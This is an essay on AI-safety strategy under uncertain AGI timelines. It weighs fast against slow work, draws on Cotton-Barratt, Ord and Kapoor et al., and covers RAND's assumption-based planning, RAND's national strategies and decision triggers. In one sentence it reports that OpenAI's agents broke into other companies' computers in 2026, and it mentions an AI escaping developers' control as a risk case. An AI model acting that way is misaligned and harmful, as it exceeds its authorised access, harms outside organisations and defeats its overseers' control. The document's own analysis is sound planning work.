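A far more detailed model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. It estimated that effective altruism's funding grew roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders. FTX's collapse showed that money for later work can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI.

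### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

In the model, fast work is worth twice as much if AGI comes early. The argument for this goes back at least to FHI in 2015. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had argued for recruiting people and choosing directions first, and doing most of the direct research later. People understand a danger better when it is close, and they can redirect money and recruits more easily than finished research.

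In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this was less true if nobody knew when the danger would come. He compared human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with it arriving "later", in 20 to 70 years. Many people would have a chance to work on the later case, but only those already around could work on the early one.

He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help as much as going from 100 to 200. He asked colleagues at FHI for three ratios and took the median answers.

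- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because researchers could see it more clearly.
- The later case would get 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely. But guesses for the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, so with the other two fixed, the result could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10.

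Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more people and so keeps growing. The calculation then depends on how much work each case has already received instead of the total amount of future work. His colleagues' median guess was that the later case had received three times as much as the early one. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. He thought the truth lay between the two results and leaned weakly towards doing more work on the early case.

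He also noticed a social problem. If AI doesn't come soon, people who spent twenty years preparing for it will look as if they wasted their time, so too few may volunteer. But if many volunteer and seem confident, they may discredit the subject if AI doesn't arrive soon.

By March 2026, in *Broad Timelines*, Ord was more worried that AI safety specialists were neglecting the possibility that transformative AI would arrive late. He thought governments and academics should do more to prepare for it coming soon, but that the specialists were already hedging strongly against that and might even be betting on it. His own median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

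Ord also objected to planning around a single date. Daniel Kokotajlo at the time put the chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything at 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but a plan designed only for it would probably be wrong.

Ord's best example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. At those odds, a slow project has to be 1.25 times as good as the fast alternative to be worth choosing. If the chance of being too late is 50%, it has to be twice as good. Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, and anyone who accepts the shorter forecasts that followed should use a chance closer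 to 50%.

Ord admits that safety work may also be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. He still guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should choose it about half the time. Ord's own slow projects turned out well. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. When he first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to start a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what the term meant. These examples may be unrepresentative, since Ord chose them and slow projects that fail are easy to forget.

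In early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at an AGI company by 2027. He worried that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. A commenter on his post, *What's the short timeline plan*, replied that such a plan had to include governments because companies couldn't resolve the geopolitical tensions that AGI would cause.

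Hobbhahn's and Ord's concerns are compatible, because a field can have many people rushing to do urgent work and still lack a plan that would succeed if AGI came in two years.

Early arrival also deserves extra weight only if people can do something about it. Suppose a million dollars would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points if AGI comes early and 0.3 points if it comes late. Preparing for early arrival is then better only if early arrival is more than 75% likely. Cotton-Barratt's logarithm implies the reverse, that the first efforts help most. This is reasonable for a problem with many easy improvements, but not for one that requires a long series of discoveries, which is how MIRI saw alignment.

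Mowshowitz wants a plan to work if superintelligence comes in 2027 and to have a fallback if it doesn't. That is a good standard for the whole field but too strict for each organization in it, since one can prepare for 2027 while another trains students. He also says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, the most valuable fast work is whatever delays superintelligence. The model can't represent such a delay because it treats *p* as fixed.

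### Whether institutions set the pace

The arguments so far assume that little time remains once AGI exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by its abilities.

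Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want people to start their analysis from such bottlenecks and ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. Two of them had made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

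They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Much of this work is slow. They also criticize people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, because they think those people share the AI companies' belief that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that this is now the main disagreement about AI risk. Many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. She suggests asking them to imagine AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics, and then to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in one year.

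The disagreement matters for the allocation model because *p* should be the chance that slow work comes too late, and AGI may arrive well before slow work stops being useful. Someone might think AGI has a 70% chance of coming early but drastic effects have only a 30% chance. Using 30% for *p* would make the best share for fast work 28% instead of 78%.

How far an organization should shift its plans depends on the danger. Job losses mostly happen after employers adopt AI, so slow adoption gives governments time to respond. But when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, the break-ins did not depend on those companies adopting AI. AI research inside a laboratory also faces fewer outside obstacles than a new drug does. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for most economic effects and much weaker for an AI that escapes its developers' control.

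Resilience doesn't fit neatly into the model's two categories. Some resilience work, such as teaching a hospital to operate without its computers, helps whether an attack comes next year or in 2040. Other work, such as reforming a drug regulator, takes years and may be useless if left half finished.

### Assumption-based planning

Kapoor and colleagues base their plans on different assumptions than the AI Futures Project does, and an organization can't tell from probabilities alone which assumptions to watch. Around the end of the Cold War, RAND, an American research organization that advises the government, developed a method for the US Army to identify such assumptions. The method, called assumption-based planning, has five steps.

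1. List the load-bearing assumptions, meaning those that would force the organization to change its plan if they were false.
2. Decide which of them could plausibly fail while the plan is in use.
3. For each, name a signpost, an event that would indicate the assumption is failing.
4. Add shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Add hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails anyway.

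RAND also uses signposts in its work on AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a crisis. Each scenario is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI, so participants have to work out what it implies about the future while they deal with the emergency.

MIRI's private research programme is a good test of the method because MIRI lost more time to a failed assumption than any of the other organizations did. Someone applying the method in 2018 could have written this.

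| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI can find a usable alternative to gradient descent in time | No working prototype by the end of 2019 | Hire engineers to test ideas quickly | Keep a small team on aligning neural networks |
| Scaling existing methods won't get close to AGI first | One model attempts many tasks without training for each | Nothing MIRI could do alone | Study the largest models available |
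| Developers will accept a slower method that they can understand | No laboratory agrees to try one | Keep up relationships with researchers | Work on rules that would bind every developer |
| The public and politicians won't listen | Polls or trial articles get a good response | None needed | Keep a small policy and communications team |

MIRI hired engineers and kept up its relationships. Its second research agenda included a hedge on technique, but MIRI put its main effort elsewhere. It had no real hedge on the last assumption, although many Americans were already worried about AI.

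The first signpost would have come about a year before MIRI announced that its research had largely failed, and GPT-3 would have met the second in May 2020. The hedges would probably have saved more time than the signposts, because MIRI spent the two years after its announcement looking for a plan. An organization with a small policy team and a few people studying language models would already have had two plans to choose between.

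Good signposts are easy to pick in hindsight, but MIRI had acknowledged the second assumption in 2018 without naming anything that would count as evidence against it.

The method can't protect an organization from an assumption nobody thinks to write down. FHI, for example, would have listed assumptions about AI and philanthropy long before one about how many new hires the Faculty of Philosophy could process. Publishing the list helps, because outsiders can point out what is missing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public, lists its assumptions on a separate page.

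### RAND's strategy for keeping options open

In 2026 RAND proposed a strategy called "Freedom of Action" for the United States. RAND argues that because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go, the government should spend money now on being able to choose later. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026) summarizes seven strategies the country might eventually need.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would have to be true |
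|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals | One country can gain a decisive advantage |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with other countries, including China | Countries can cooperate, and people can coexist with AI |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally and get ready for incidents | People can coexist with AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | Countries can agree to restrain AI |
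| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Governments can suppress AI programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements so that some people survive | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than developing it |

The choice between them also depends on how soon AI's risks will outweigh its benefits. If that point is close, RAND favours buying time and building defences.

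Several of RAND's recommended investments would be useful under more than one strategy. The government would pay for AI safety research, develop technology for verifying agreements, modernize its security agencies, and write emergency plans. For example, both a moratorium and co-development need verification technology. It takes years to develop, so a government that waits until it wants a treaty may be unable to have one.

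Two other RAND publications take a similar approach. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and then identifies "no-regret" steps to begin with. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

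Money spent on keeping all seven strategies open isn't available for the best one. Some of the strategies also conflict. A country that races for dominance makes its rivals less willing to accept a moratorium, and every year of rapid development makes a halt harder to arrange. A government following RAND's advice still has to decide which strategies to protect most.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly aims to accelerate AI. He compares it to spending all one's money on a car's engine and none on seatbelts or brakes.

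### Writing a trigger

Options are valuable only if somebody uses them in time. A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, after which an organization must review or change its plan. Unlike with a signpost, the organization has already agreed what it will do.

Triggers partly address Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, because an organization that has already agreed what counts as a sign doesn't have to argue about it when the sign appears.

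Most of the difficulty is in choosing the trigger event. "If AI progress speeds up dramatically" is a poor trigger because two honest people could disagree about whether it had happened in a given year. A good trigger includes a measurement, a threshold, a date and who will publish the result.

An organization could use tests by Kapoor and colleagues to decide when to reconsider its plans. The researchers see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so they ask AI agents to carry out open-ended research projects and have experts review the papers. The experts rejected the first papers, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. A charity that funds five-year doctorates could decide now that if experts accept such papers in two consecutive rounds, its board will vote within 60 days on moving a third of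 the money to shorter fellowships and will publish its reasons.

A trigger that requires the board to vote is easier to accept than one that moves the money automatically, and it does less damage if the test was flawed. But it is also easier to evade. Requiring the board to publish its reasons makes evasion more embarrassing, and a deadline prevents the board from delaying the vote until it no longer matters.

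An organization that sets a trigger should also specify what it will do if the measurement stops being useful. The AI Futures Project now has less trust in one measure, the length of task AI can complete. An organization whose trigger is based on that measure would need a replacement, and should choose one before it knows what result the replacement will give.

Somebody with little to lose from the answer should judge whether the event has happened. Anthropic's revised promise to pause depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it is leading the race, and Anthropic would be worse off if it decided that it is. A small charity has the same problem when the people who run a programme decide whether to close it. The charity could ask a funder or a named outsider to judge, as long as that person has access to the evidence.

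Finally, a trigger needs a condition for reversing the change it sets off, because forecasts move both ways. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after lengthening them. Reorganizing after each of that year's updates would have taken up much of an organization's time.

An organization can avoid this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds. With the model's numbers, it might raise its share of fast work from 28% to 50% when the chance of early AGI goes above 50%, and lower it again only when the chance falls below 30%. While the chance is between those thresholds, keeping its current share loses it at most about 3% of the value it could achieve, which is probably less than it would lose by retraining staff and breaking promises to students. It should also say whose forecast it will use, and require a lower forecast to last for some time, perhaps a year, before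 it switches back. 80,000 Hours could have included a condition like this in its original announcement, before anyone knew that its forecast would move within a year.
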